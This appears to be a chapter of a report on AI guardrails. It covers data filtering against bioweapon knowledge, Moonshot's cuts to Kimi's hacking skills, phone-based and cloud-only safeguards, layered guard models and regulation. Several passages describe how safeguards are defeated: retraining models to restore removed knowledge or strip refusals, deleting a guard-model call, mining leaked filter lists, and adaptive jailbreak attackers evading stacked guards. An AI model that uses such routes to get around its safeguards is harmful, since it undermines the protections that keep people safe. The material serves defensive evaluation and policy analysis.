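The researchers filtered the documents in two stages. First, a program searched for words from a list compiled by a language model from about 24,000 biology papers. More than 90% of documents had fewer than two such words and were kept. A small classifier then checked the rest to separate dangerous biology from ordinary biology. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. They also tried a stricter version that skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list had caught, over 8% of the total.

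The researchers tested what the models had learned with a public set of multiple-choice questions on topics such as virology and the genetic modification of viruses, which serve as a harmless proxy for knowledge of weapons. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for blind guessing, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version that scored each answer separately, so the model couldn't compare the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. Their general knowledge showed no decline.

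The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by retraining the models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models substantially resisted this, withstanding more than ten times as much retraining as models protected by earlier methods. One of those earlier methods, a safeguard added after training, soon stopped working even when the researchers retrained the model on harmless Wikipedia articles, as a company might do with its own documents. The filtered models still lacked the removed knowledge after such retraining.

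An attacker could still afford more retraining than this. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors, which would cost roughly $100 to rent, and a longer run would cost little more. O'Brien and colleagues expect attackers to have more trouble finding good training material. The stand-in questions and documents cost over $200,000 to create, and real instructions for a weapon would be harder to collect. Nobody has tested how much such material an attacker would need.

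A more serious limitation is that the filtered model can still use information it is given. When the researchers gave it a summary of a biology paper and asked about its contents, it did well. An agent with web search could look up what it never learned, though its user could also search for it. Disrupting the model's handling of biology after training helped with this problem, but no combination of safeguards withstood an attack that retrained the model and then supplied the answers with the questions.

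Filtering training data may also work against only some kinds of harm. Models that other researchers trained without toxic text did not reliably resist attacks and were sometimes easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts that appear in few documents, such as how to modify a particular virus, while a model can be abusive without special knowledge. Their evidence comes from small models that answer quiz questions, and a much larger model might work out some of the missing facts from general science.

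### Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, Moonshot tried a similar approach to limit its model's hacking ability, with a model more than 400 times as large. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the company had noticed the model getting better at exploiting software flaws as training continued, though nobody had set out to teach it to hack. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in a later round of general training and in the practice tasks that rewarded the model for success. It removed that material from both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

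Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. Each task concerned a recently published flaw in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had to make the program run code of the model's choosing. The version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released model solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

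Without the cuts, the score would have risen by 57.2 percentage points from one model to the next. The cuts reduced that gain by 9.5 points, about a sixth. The released model fails twice as often as the unfiltered version, but a criminal with several flaws to choose from will usually succeed with one of them.

Two things could explain why the effect was so much weaker than in *Deep Ignorance*. Moonshot started from the existing Kimi K3, which had already learned from its original training data, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data from the start of training. Hacking also relies heavily on ordinary programming. Someone who understands how a program uses memory already knows much of what they need to misuse it, and a developer can't remove that knowledge without making the model worse at its main job. Moonshot's comparison can't separate these explanations because Moonshot didn't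 train a model from scratch without the security material.

Moonshot said it did not want a freely available model to push the limits of what AI can do in cyberattacks. It says Kimi K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. The open model DeepSeek V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on Moonshot's test, so a criminal could already get slightly more help from it than from Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot also argues that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old code that nobody else reviews. Both arguments are reasonable, but a developer who promises only to stay behind the leaders can release a more dangerous model each time the leaders advance.

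*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that another developer, the Chinese company Z.ai, delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the cybersecurity risk. In Z.ai's own tests, the model was slightly better than Claude Mythos 5 at finding and confirming flaws in source code. A delay gives software companies time to repair flaws while the model is available only through its developer's service, where filters can still run. After the weights are published, protection depends on how many of those flaws people have fixed.

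### Models built into a phone's operating system

A model can run on a user's device and still have a guardrail that the user and the app's developer can't easily remove. Apple and Google supply small models as part of their phones' operating systems. An app sends a request to the operating system and gets an answer, but has no access to the model's parameters. The vendor can therefore put a filter between the app and the model, much as a provider does on its servers, while the text stays on the phone.

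Apple opened its model to other companies' apps in September 2025 through the Foundation Models framework, a set of programming tools. The model has about 3 billion parameters and works without an internet connection. Apple's guardrails check both the prompt and the answer. If either fails the check, the app receives an error, and the developer decides what to show the user.

In the 2025 version, developers could relax these checks only for transforming text that the user already had. A news app may need to summarise a report of a murder, for example, which the default guardrails might block. With the permissive setting, the framework no longer returned guardrail errors for plain-text answers, though the model could still decline to answer. The default checks still applied if the app asked for structured data, such as a list of names and dates. Developers could add stricter rules, but no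 setting removed all of Apple's safeguards.

On Android, a system service called AICore runs Google's small model, Gemini Nano, and applies Google's safety checks. The tools Google offered app developers in 2025 let them adjust settings such as the length and randomness of answers, but not switch off the checks. Google gave its cloud customers more freedom, but they have accounts and contracts with the company, while a phone app may have millions of anonymous users, including children.

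These guardrails are also harder to tamper with than a guard model on a laptop. Google's tools don't run on a phone whose owner has unlocked the bootloader, the program that controls which operating system may start. But it is hard to keep guardrails secret on hardware that other people own. In July 2025 a developer published decrypted copies of filter files that Apple had shipped with its models, including lists of phrases to reject or replace. Anyone who reads such a list can look for wording it doesn't cover.

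Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed 71 studies of models that run on devices, published between 2019 and 2025, and found a mismatch between the attacks and the defences. About half of the proposed defences protected the developer's intellectual property, mainly against people who want to copy the model. Roughly a third of the attack papers concerned adversarial inputs, which are designed to make a model give a wrong result, but none of the defence papers dealt with these.

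The vendor's guardrail covers only the vendor's model. A developer who finds Apple's rules too strict can include a small open-weight model in the app and choose which guardrails to add, though this makes the download much larger. Few developers will do this for a writing assistant or a news summary. The built-in models are also too small to help much with serious misuse, so their filters mostly keep content suitable for the reader.

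### OpenAI's cloud-only agreement with the Department of War

To keep its guardrails in place, a provider can refuse to let the model leave its servers. OpenAI made this a condition of its agreement to let the US Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) use its models on classified networks. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (28 February 2026) lists three prohibited uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores.

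The department can use the models only through the cloud. OpenAI runs the safeguards and has full discretion over them. It does not supply models without safety training or install models on "edge devices", which would include a drone's onboard computer. OpenAI says this arrangement lets it run and update classifiers to check for itself that the department is respecting the limits. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances are also involved, and OpenAI can end the contract if the department breaks its terms. By contrast, OpenAI says, other AI companies have reduced their technical safeguards for national security work and relied mainly on usage policies.

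If the department had the weights, OpenAI would depend entirely on the contract and have no way of knowing how anyone was using the model. With cloud access, OpenAI can see requests and refuse them, but the safeguards may still fail to detect the prohibited uses.

OpenAI argues that its models can't power fully autonomous weapons because that would require a model on the weapon. A drone does need an onboard model if it must act within a fraction of a second or has lost its connection. But a model in the cloud could still choose targets from a stream of images and send those targets to weapons that carry out the attack. To stop that, a classifier would have to identify the task from the text and images it received, and determine whether an officer had approved the result. OpenAI faces the same difficulty with penetration testers, because it can't tell from a prompt whether they are authorised.

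Critics were more concerned about the contract's wording. It permits use for "all lawful purposes", and it bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy already requires human control. The original text required surveillance to comply with existing authorities, including Executive Order 12333, which governs foreign intelligence gathering. Mike Masnick, who had proposed the user-chosen filters for social networks, objected that intelligence agencies had used this order to collect Americans' communications from cables outside the country. He argued that the agreement therefore allowed the surveillance that OpenAI said it prohibited.

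On 2 March, OpenAI announced additional wording that bars anyone from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of US persons. It also covers personal data bought from commercial sellers, which the original had not mentioned. OpenAI said the department had assured it that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. The amendment answers part of the criticism, but the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave room for data about Americans that an agency collects while looking for someone else. A classifier can't easily distinguish such collection from intentional surveillance.

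OpenAI says the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules as they stood at signing, so a later change in the law would not loosen the limits. That protects against one way of weakening the agreement, if both sides read the contract as OpenAI does.

Anthropic had rejected the department's terms. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* quotes Anthropic's statement that no "intimidation or punishment" would change its position on mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Neither company's position limits what the department does with other models. The department can download an open-weight model, remove any guard that came with it and install the model on a drone without asking the developer.

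## Do several layers of guardrails catch more than one?

Several layers of guardrails usually catch more than one does, but often much less than simple arithmetic suggests, and they also block more harmless requests. The usual advice is to stack guardrails because every placement has gaps. Employees can avoid a company's gateway by using their phones, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its guard. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) points out that people rarely state the reasoning behind stacking, which is that one detector may catch what another misses.

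### Coverage times detection

A guardrail can stop only the requests that reach it. The share of bad requests it catches is therefore its coverage (the share that reach it) multiplied by its detection rate (the share of those that it recognises).

Suppose only 60% of bad requests pass through a gateway, which detects 95% of those it checks. The gateway then catches 57% of all bad requests. A filter on employees' laptops that checks 90% of bad requests and detects 80% of those catches 72%, so the weaker detector stops more. If the two fail independently, 43% of bad requests get past the gateway and 28% of those also get past the laptop filter. That leaves about 12%, so together they catch about 88%.

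The laptop filter and the gateway may not fail independently, even if their classifiers have nothing in common, because an employee who switches to a personal phone avoids both. If every request that never reaches the laptop filter also bypasses the gateway, their combined catch rate falls to 83%. In that case, even a perfect classifier at the gateway would add less than one percentage point. If the gateway receives all the requests that never reach the laptop filter, the two catch 91%. Before buying a better classifier, a company should find out which requests reach neither layer.

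### How false alarms add up

Suppose a company receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Each layer checks every request, catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. If the layers' errors are independent, the results depend on how the company combines the layers' verdicts.

| Rule | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | 90 | About 5,000 |
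| Two layers, block on any flag | 99 | About 10,000 |
| Three layers, block on any flag | 99.9 | About 14,900 |
| Three layers, block if at least two flag | 97.2 | About 75 |
| Three layers, block only if all flag | 72.9 | Fewer than 1 |

The second layer blocks about 550 more harmless requests for each extra harmful one it stops. The third blocks about 5,500, because so few harmful requests get past the first two.

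The favorable figure of 75 for blocking when two of three layers agree depends heavily on the layers making independent errors. All three may flag a security student's legitimate question about malware, and requiring two flags would still block it. *WAInjectBench* (2025), a test of prompt-injection detectors for web-browsing agents, describes the same trade-off. Blocking on any flag catches more attacks, while requiring agreement reduces false alarms but misses more attacks.

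Attacks are so rare that false alarms outnumber real cases here, as with IBM's self-harm detector. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) suggests one remedy, which is to check only at important moments, such as before a large payment. Attacks make up a larger share of what the guardrail checks at those moments, and a short interruption is easier to justify.

### Layers that miss the same requests

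Alotaibi and Ahmed give a formula for two layers that do not fail independently. If the layers miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the attacks, the share that gets past both is:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The correlation between two layers' misses, ρ, is 0 if the layers fail independently and 1 if they are equally good and always miss the same attacks. When each layer misses 10% of attacks, the pair misses 1% at a correlation of 0, 5.5% at 0.5 and the full 10% at 1. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives the example of ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten would fail at once in only one in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but they protect no better than one technique if they always fail together.

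A company that runs the same guard model in its application and at its gateway gains little from the second check, because the model will normally make the same mistake twice when it reads the same text. Buying the second guard from another company may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models often chose the same wrong answer to test questions. In an extreme case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models tended to have more similar errors. These were general models answering questions, but developers build many guards by retraining such models.

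Some attacks are also harder to detect. *Send a SCOUT First* (2026) found that prompt-injection detectors differed in which samples they got wrong, but their misses were most concentrated in one category of well-hidden attacks.

### What happened when researchers stacked guardrails

Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested 15 defences alone and in combination, using the most effective of 19 jailbreak methods. When they combined guard models, a flag from any of them blocked the exchange. Among guards that check the model's answer, Llama Guard reduced successful attacks by 67.0% and WildGuard by 70.8%. The two together achieved 83.7%, compared with about 90% if they had failed independently. Four guards achieved 87.6%, compared with about 97% if independent. The comparison is rough because these figures are averages over five attack methods and two older models, but the third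 and fourth guards added little.

Luo and Han chose attacks that worked well on unprotected models, but a real attacker can adapt to the guardrails. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested this by putting seven layers around Vicuna, a small open model, and giving an automated attacker knowledge of the defences. The attacker tried 100 harmful tasks in each of three runs.

One layer, a guard model with 8 billion parameters, provided nearly all the protection. It cut the attacker's success rate from 74% to 3% on its own, and all seven layers together cut it to about 2%, a difference too small to mean much. Without the guard model, the best of the other six layers let through 65% of attacks alone, and all six together let through 57%. That was more than the 47% predicted from the tasks that had got past every layer in separate tests, and far more than the 14% predicted by multiplying the six success rates.

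That multiplication fails partly because five of the six layers barely affected the attacker. A filter for unusual text blocked every prompt that carried one type of machine-made suffix, but none that the attacker had written in fluent sentences. Against a fluent attacker, the system had little more than one effective layer.

The experiment also suggests that similarity between layers doesn't fully explain why they miss the same attacks. Misses among the six weaker layers had correlations of 0.49 to 0.65. But when the researchers attacked Vicuna twice with no guardrails, the two sets of successes had a correlation of 0.62. Much of the overlap therefore came from tasks that Vicuna could easily be made to do, whichever layer was in place.

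The company may need more than the guard model. A second automated attacker, which rewrote its own prompts, got past that guard 19% of the time, even though it made about a thirtieth as many attempts. The guard's 3% applies to only one kind of attacker. These tests used small models and single prompts, so the exact figures may not apply to a large commercial system.

Stacking also made the system much less useful for ordinary users. Vicuna alone refused 8 of 100 harmless prompts. When each layer was tested separately, at least one led to a refusal on 60 of those prompts, but the full stack refused 83. Some layers rewrite the prompt or add instructions, and together they caused 23 refusals that none had caused alone. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026), by another team, reports that a full set of defences raised false alarms to 21.6% and cut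 the share of tasks completed from 93.5% to 78.4%.

### Combining different kinds of check

Layers complement each other better when they use different evidence. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) examined 731 sessions in which tampered tools had a confirmed malicious effect. A scanner missed 615 of them. A detector that used records from the operating system's kernel caught 566 of those. The remaining 49 sessions got past both, close to the 48 expected if the two had failed independently.

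But a weak layer isn't worth adding just because it is independent. The kernel detector alone missed 57 sessions, and the scanner caught only 8 of them. The choice of detector mattered more. With a different detector that used the same kind of records, the two layers together missed 155 sessions.

Cunningham and colleagues gained more by adding their probe to a classifier than by adding a second classifier. The probe's scores correlated less with the classifier's scores than the two classifiers' scores did with each other.

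Several guardrails can also catch more than one when each checks for a different problem. NVIDIA's *Measuring the Effectiveness and Performance of AI Guardrails in Generative AI Applications* describes a company chatbot tested on 215 interactions. With only its written instructions, the system detected 75% of policy violations. Adding a harmful-content filter raised this to 83%, then a jailbreak detector raised it to 89.1%, and a check that kept the conversation on topic raised it to 98.9%. The topic check added the most because none of the earlier guardrails covered that problem. NVIDIA sells these guardrails, and its article gives no separate false-alarm rate.

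Occasionally one suitable check is enough. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), attackers tried to make models reveal secrets. An output filter with fixed rules stopped every leak in 15,000 attacks. Stacking defences that relied on the model's own judgement did not prevent every leak, but the worst one scored only 0.10 for severity, compared with 0.9 or more for each defence alone. A fixed rule suits this task because the operator knows the secret in advance.

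### Delay and contradictory verdicts

If several checks run at the same time, the user waits only for the slowest, though the company pays for all of them. In NVIDIA's test, the first set of checks added 0.38 seconds to an average response, and the next two guardrails added only 0.07 and 0.08 seconds. Luo and Han measured 0.48 seconds for a combination of four guard models and 2.16 seconds for their most protective stack.

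Two smaller guards on the prompt slightly reduced the average response time, because blocked prompts never reached the main model. On GPT-5.4-mini, this pair cut successful attacks by 90.4% and refused 1.2% of 250 harmless but suspicious-looking questions. The four-guard combination cut attacks only slightly more, by 92.3%, but refused 8.0% of the harmless questions. On one of Google's small models, the extra guards helped more, raising the reduction in attacks from 84.8% to 96.1%.

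More guards also mean more disagreements. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) compared three guards on the same answers using kappa, a measure that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.66 for Llama Guard and WildGuard, and 0.47 and 0.48 for the other two pairs. The guards flagged fairly similar shares of the answers, between 14% and 20%, but each was more sensitive to certain harms. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) attributes some of the inconsistency between guards to differences in policy, so two guards can disagree because their developers define "unsafe" differently as well as because one has made a mistake.

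Blocking on any flag means the strictest guard on each topic settles such disagreements. The hospital's application may identify a user as a pharmacist who is allowed to ask about toxic doses, but a general filter at the gateway can still block her question. When two layers apply the same rule, it makes sense to give more weight to the one with the relevant information. Her profession is no reason to override a filter for patient names, though, because she could still have pasted in a patient's record.

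### A cheap filter followed by a costly check

A company can use a filter that needs little computing power to flag requests for a closer check, instead of letting every layer block requests. The filter can then be very sensitive, because a false alarm uses some computing time but does not turn anyone away.

Suppose the cheap filter in the earlier example flags 98 of the 100 harmful requests and 5% of the harmless ones. The roughly 50,000 flagged requests go to a better classifier, which catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. Together they stop 93 harmful requests and block about 250 harmless ones, while the single layer stops 90 and blocks 5,000. If the better classifier costs 20 times as much per request as the filter, the two-stage system costs about a tenth as much as running the better classifier on every request.

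The second classifier will probably do worse than this, since it receives only the requests that look suspicious. Even if it wrongly flagged 5% of them, the system would block about 2,500 harmless requests, half as many as the single layer would.

The first stage must use very little compute because it runs on every exchange. In an early version of Anthropic's two-stage system, the first classifier was about a third of the size of the second and passed on only about 10% of exchanges, but it still accounted for 77% of the total compute. That is one reason the later switch to a probe saved so much.

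*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that detects requests for help with cyberattacks. It allows requests with low scores, blocks those with high scores and sends the uncertain ones, about 8%, to a language model. This combination made fewer errors than either part alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost of sending everything to the language model. The margins of error were wide, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

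A second layer sometimes adds very little. In *CT0* (2026), a fast filter takes about 8 milliseconds and passes the requests it is uncertain about, about a third of the total, to a slower model. Together they caught 94.4% of harmful requests and wrongly flagged 14.8% of harmless ones. With a stricter setting, the fast filter alone did about as well, catching 95.5% and wrongly flagging 16.2%. On a smaller sample, the slower model alone caught 96.7%, with a false-alarm rate similar to the combination's.

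A second check must also be able to release a request. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, studied a gateway from their own research group that sends borderline prompts to a second classifier. In a test on 25,000 prompts, the gateway sent 7,453 to the second classifier, and only 237 of those were harmless. The gateway's cautious rules kept nearly all of the 7,453 blocked even if the second classifier judged them safe. The classifier could therefore change at most 152 decisions, all of them about attacks. Replacing it with a much stronger one made almost no difference.

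Two-stage checking works best when attacks are rare, false alarms cause serious problems and the second check is clearly more accurate than the first. Its main weakness is that an attack the first check misses never reaches the second. Blocking whenever any layer raises a flag is safer when a single miss could do permanent damage and users can tolerate interruptions, for instance when an agent is about to delete a company's records. It also suits layers that look for different things, since a clean result from a malware classifier is no reason to ignore a filter that has found a confidential contract.

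### Relying on someone else's layer

Developers of guardrails often tell customers to use other protections too. *UniGuard* (2026) recommends using its guard model alongside human oversight, logging and a way to appeal. Anthropic advises customers not to rely on inference hooks alone. This is good advice, but it can encourage each party to relax its own checks.

Suppose the gateway team and the application team could each catch 90% of attacks. After complaints about false alarms, each loosens its filter until it catches only 70%, assuming the other will catch the rest. If the layers fail independently, together they catch 91%, barely more than one strict layer would. If their misses have a correlation of 0.3, they catch about 85%, less than one strict layer would.

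*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) measured a check that removes planted false passages before a model reads them. The check helped only about a third as much when a later layer was already on, because both dealt with the same passages. If separate teams ran the two layers, neither would discover this overlap by testing only its own filter.

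Teams need to test the whole stack, then repeat the test with individual layers switched off. They also have to decide how the gateway should handle borderline prompts when a layer is off. When Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş switched off their second classifier, 674 decisions changed if the gateway stopped holding those prompts for review, but only 135 changed if it left them unresolved and blocked most of them by default. With the gateway's own emergency setting, which treats borderline prompts as malicious, 12 changed.

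## Who decides the rules, and who answers when a guardrail fails?

Suppose a hospital's chatbot gives a patient a dangerous answer that has passed checks in the application, at the gateway and on the model provider's servers. Each of the three operators can claim that another should have caught it. Similarly, a pharmacist whose question is wrongly blocked may not know which of the three blocked it. Long before chatbots existed, internet companies were arguing about who in such a chain should set the rules.

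### The argument over internet infrastructure

A website depends on many companies that its visitors never deal with, such as the registrar that manages its domain name and the firms that carry its traffic or process its payments. Engineers call this chain of services the stack, with social networks at the top and internet providers near the bottom. *Why Infrastructure Providers Should Not Police Content*, a statement signed by more than 50 organisations, argues that companies low in the stack should almost never make decisions about content. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, launched Protect the Stack, the website that hosts the statement.

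The statement objects that these companies have only blunt tools. A social network can remove one post, whereas Amazon's hosting business can only cut off a whole site or account. Infrastructure companies also rarely have any relationship with the people who write or read the content, so they can't easily warn those people or hear an appeal. Readers simply find that a link no longer works. A company that removes one thing will also face demands to remove more. After Cloudflare stopped protecting a neo-Nazi site, it reported a sharp rise in requests from authoritarian governments to do the same to human rights organisations.

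Cloudflare, whose AI gateway appeared earlier, mainly protects websites against attacks that flood them with traffic. It agreed with much of this argument but made exceptions. In August 2019 it dropped the forum 8chan, where the suspect in a mass shooting in El Paso, Texas, appeared to have posted a statement just before the attack. In *Terminating Service for 8Chan*, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, called the site "lawless by design". He also wrote that his company was not a government and lacked the political legitimacy to decide which content was good or bad. He argued that a company like Cloudflare can't apply its policies transparently and consistently because users can't see it. Many of its customers also run their own platforms, and a stricter policy at Cloudflare would override theirs.

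Three years later, Cloudflare blocked Kiwi Farms, a forum known for organised harassment. Days earlier, it had published a policy, quoted by the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, against voluntarily withdrawing its protection against cyberattacks. Prince wrote in *Blocking Kiwifarms* that threats on the forum had escalated over 48 hours into an immediate danger to human life, and that the police were moving too slowly. He wanted a procedure that would let infrastructure companies work quickly with legal authorities in an emergency. None existed, so Cloudflare decided alone and asked others not to treat the decision as a precedent.

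A company that always waits for a court may wait while someone is killed, but one that acts in emergencies has to decide for itself what counts as an emergency. OpenAI makes a similar judgement when it reports a conversation to the police.

Such a decision matters less when the customer can easily find a replacement. EFF pointed out that Kiwi Farms switched to a modified version of a free tool to defend itself against attacks. In another post, EFF argued that a business should not claim to be "infrastructure" if it isn't crucial to keeping a site online, and that whether it is crucial can change over time and with the resources of the person it cuts off.

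### Models as content and as tools

Websites that distribute AI models have to consider both what a model contains and what people might do with it. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) begins with GPT-4chan, a model that the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained on more than 130 million posts from a far-right message board. Kilcher used the model to run a chatbot that posted over 30,000 messages on the board, then uploaded the model to Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models.

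Hugging Face had no content policy for this case. Its chief executive first suggested leaving the model online with more warnings but removing the feature that let visitors try it in their browser. The company then decided to block access altogether. One user objected that "a model is a tool", which raises the question of how a platform could police how people use it.

Gorwa and Veale argue that a model is both a tool and content. It can reproduce parts of its training data, so hosting the model may sometimes amount to hosting that material. It can also produce any number of new texts or pictures, so it may do more harm than a single post. They write that a marketplace can judge a model by considering what the developer intended, waiting for evidence that people have misused it, or estimating what people might do with it. These approaches resemble the legal standards of intent, knowledge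 and strict liability (responsibility regardless of fault).

Judging intent is easiest, but it depends on developers being honest. Civitai, a marketplace for image models, seemed to send models for human approval only if the uploader had labelled them as representing a real person or a child. Someone who makes a model to produce abuse images is unlikely to say so. Users could also keep models that Civitai later removed. When the site tightened its rules in 2023, one user described spending an hour downloading models of celebrities in case it removed them.

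### Is a model provider infrastructure?

The comparison with Cloudflare is weakest on authorship. Cloudflare delivers pages that other people wrote, while a model provider's own system produces the answer. Even though the user asked for the answer, the provider can't easily claim to be only passing on someone else's words.

A provider also has more precise tools than most infrastructure companies. It can withhold one reply, explain why and let the conversation continue. On its own chatbot site, it has accounts, notices and support staff, much as a social network does.

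The comparison works better when another company's application sits between the provider and the user. The hospital's pharmacist may not know whose model she is using or whose rules apply to her. If OpenAI suspends an entire organisation because of one unidentified user, that is as blunt as taking down a whole website over one page. Prince's worry about overriding customers' policies also applies when a publisher of crime novels rents a model with a strict violence filter.

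EFF's case for restraint is strongest where adults disagree about what is fit to read. Users can sometimes choose their own filters for such material, as they can on Bluesky. The case is much weaker when someone asks for help with a weapon, because the people at risk have no say in the choice of filter and the provider's model would write the instructions.

Cloudflare's AI gateway is consistent with what Prince wrote in 2019. It supplies the classifier, but the customer chooses which categories to block. This gives the decision to an organisation that users can identify, but it doesn't stop a careless or dishonest customer from choosing badly.

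### How the EU divides the duties

Prince said limits on content should come from lawmakers. The EU's AI Act sets some limits for AI and divides responsibility for meeting them according to each company's role. A company may have more than one role. OpenAI, for example, supplies models to other businesses and sells ChatGPT under its own name.

The Act's strictest requirements, apart from its bans, concern "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists examples such as software that sorts CVs, marks exams or scores credit applicants. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed these requirements, partly because the technical standards were late.

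| Role | Main duties | When they apply |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model, such as a large language model | Document the model, inform companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and summarise the training data | Since 2 August 2025 for new models; from 2 August 2027 for those already on the market |
| Provider of one of the most capable models | The same duties, plus assessing and reducing serious risks, protecting the model from theft and reporting serious incidents | The same dates |
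| Provider of a high-risk system, such as a company selling a CV-sorting tool | Manage risks, test the system, build in logging and make human oversight possible | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment; 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products |
| Deployer of a high-risk system, such as an employer using that tool | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor it and keep logs | The same dates as for the system's provider |

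The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. A company that builds on someone else's model normally becomes the provider of its own system, not of the model. Under the Commission's guidelines, the company takes on the model provider's duties if it retrains the model with more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original.

Summarising a customer contract would not normally be high-risk. But if the employer turned the same assistant into a tool for ranking job applicants, the employer would take over the duties of a high-risk system's provider. Under the amended Act, the software company that supplied the assistant would have to hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system can fail, and give the employer access for testing.

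However, the software company doesn't have to help if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its assistant into a high-risk system. One sentence in the product's documentation could therefore leave the employer with a provider's duties but without the information needed to fulfil them. Employers planning such a change should check the documentation before they start.

The amendments also require the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, including the company behind its AI model, to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. A company selling a CV-sorting tool could use that agreement to find out which problems the model provider's filters cover and which it must handle itself.

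### The Code of Practice

The Act sets a general duty to reduce serious risks from the most capable models, and a voluntary Code of Practice published in July 2025 gives more detail. The Code covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and harmful manipulation. The Act presumes that a model is among the most capable if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it.

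A company that signs the code's safety chapter must state in advance what level of risk it will accept, test the model against that level, and add safeguards that hold up against jailbreaks and attempts to retrain the model. The code's examples include filtering training data, training the model to refuse, checking its inputs and outputs, limiting access to vetted users, and keeping the model's parameters private at first. Companies can choose among these, so the code doesn't require a classifier on the provider's servers. But a company that publishes its model's parameters can't rely on such a classifier and must show that the risk is acceptable without it.

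Signatories must also report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. They must file a first report within 10 days of learning that their model was involved in a death, or within 2 days if it was involved in a serious disruption to critical infrastructure. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

Following the code helps a company show compliance but doesn't guarantee it. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, explains that only formal "harmonised standards" create a legal presumption that a company complies. The Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

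### A ban that depends on safeguards

On 2 December 2026, the EU began banning AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Under the ban, whether a system can legally be sold depends partly on its guardrails.

Companies may not sell a system intended to make such images. They also may not sell a system that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them without significant technical modification, unless it has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The amending law's introduction lists possible measures, including training the model to refuse, checking prompts and outputs, and detecting abuse. A company that runs its system through a website may also have to follow up on reports of misuse. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives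 the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The law requires measures that match the current state of the art and sufficiently reduce the likelihood of abuse. It also requires the company to respond when people find a way around them, much as model providers already patch their classifiers after each new jailbreak. Lawmakers did not demand a perfect filter. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a group that studies the social effects of automated systems, had pointed out that it is virtually impossible to guarantee that people can't get around a safeguard.

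A deployer breaks the ban only if it uses a system in order to make the banned images. A fashion company that uses a poorly protected image generator for ordinary advertisements doesn't break it, and neither does one that produces a banned image by accident. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people using AI for personal, non-professional reasons. A man who makes a fake nude picture of his former partner at home would therefore usually fall under criminal law, while the AI Act would apply to the company that supplied the system.

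The phrase "significant technical modification" may cause trouble for open models. Retraining a model to remove its refusals probably qualifies, but deleting the one line of code that sends each prompt to a guard model may not, since almost any programmer could do it. If regulators decide it doesn't qualify, developers of open image models will need to build protection into the model itself. However, under the law, which corrective measures are reasonable depends partly on a system's release strategy, including whether it is released as open source.

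### California's operator and operating system

California has passed two laws that put duties at different points on a request's path. Its companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to the operator, meaning whoever makes the chatbot available to users in the state. If a start-up builds a companion app on another company's model, the start-up is the operator.

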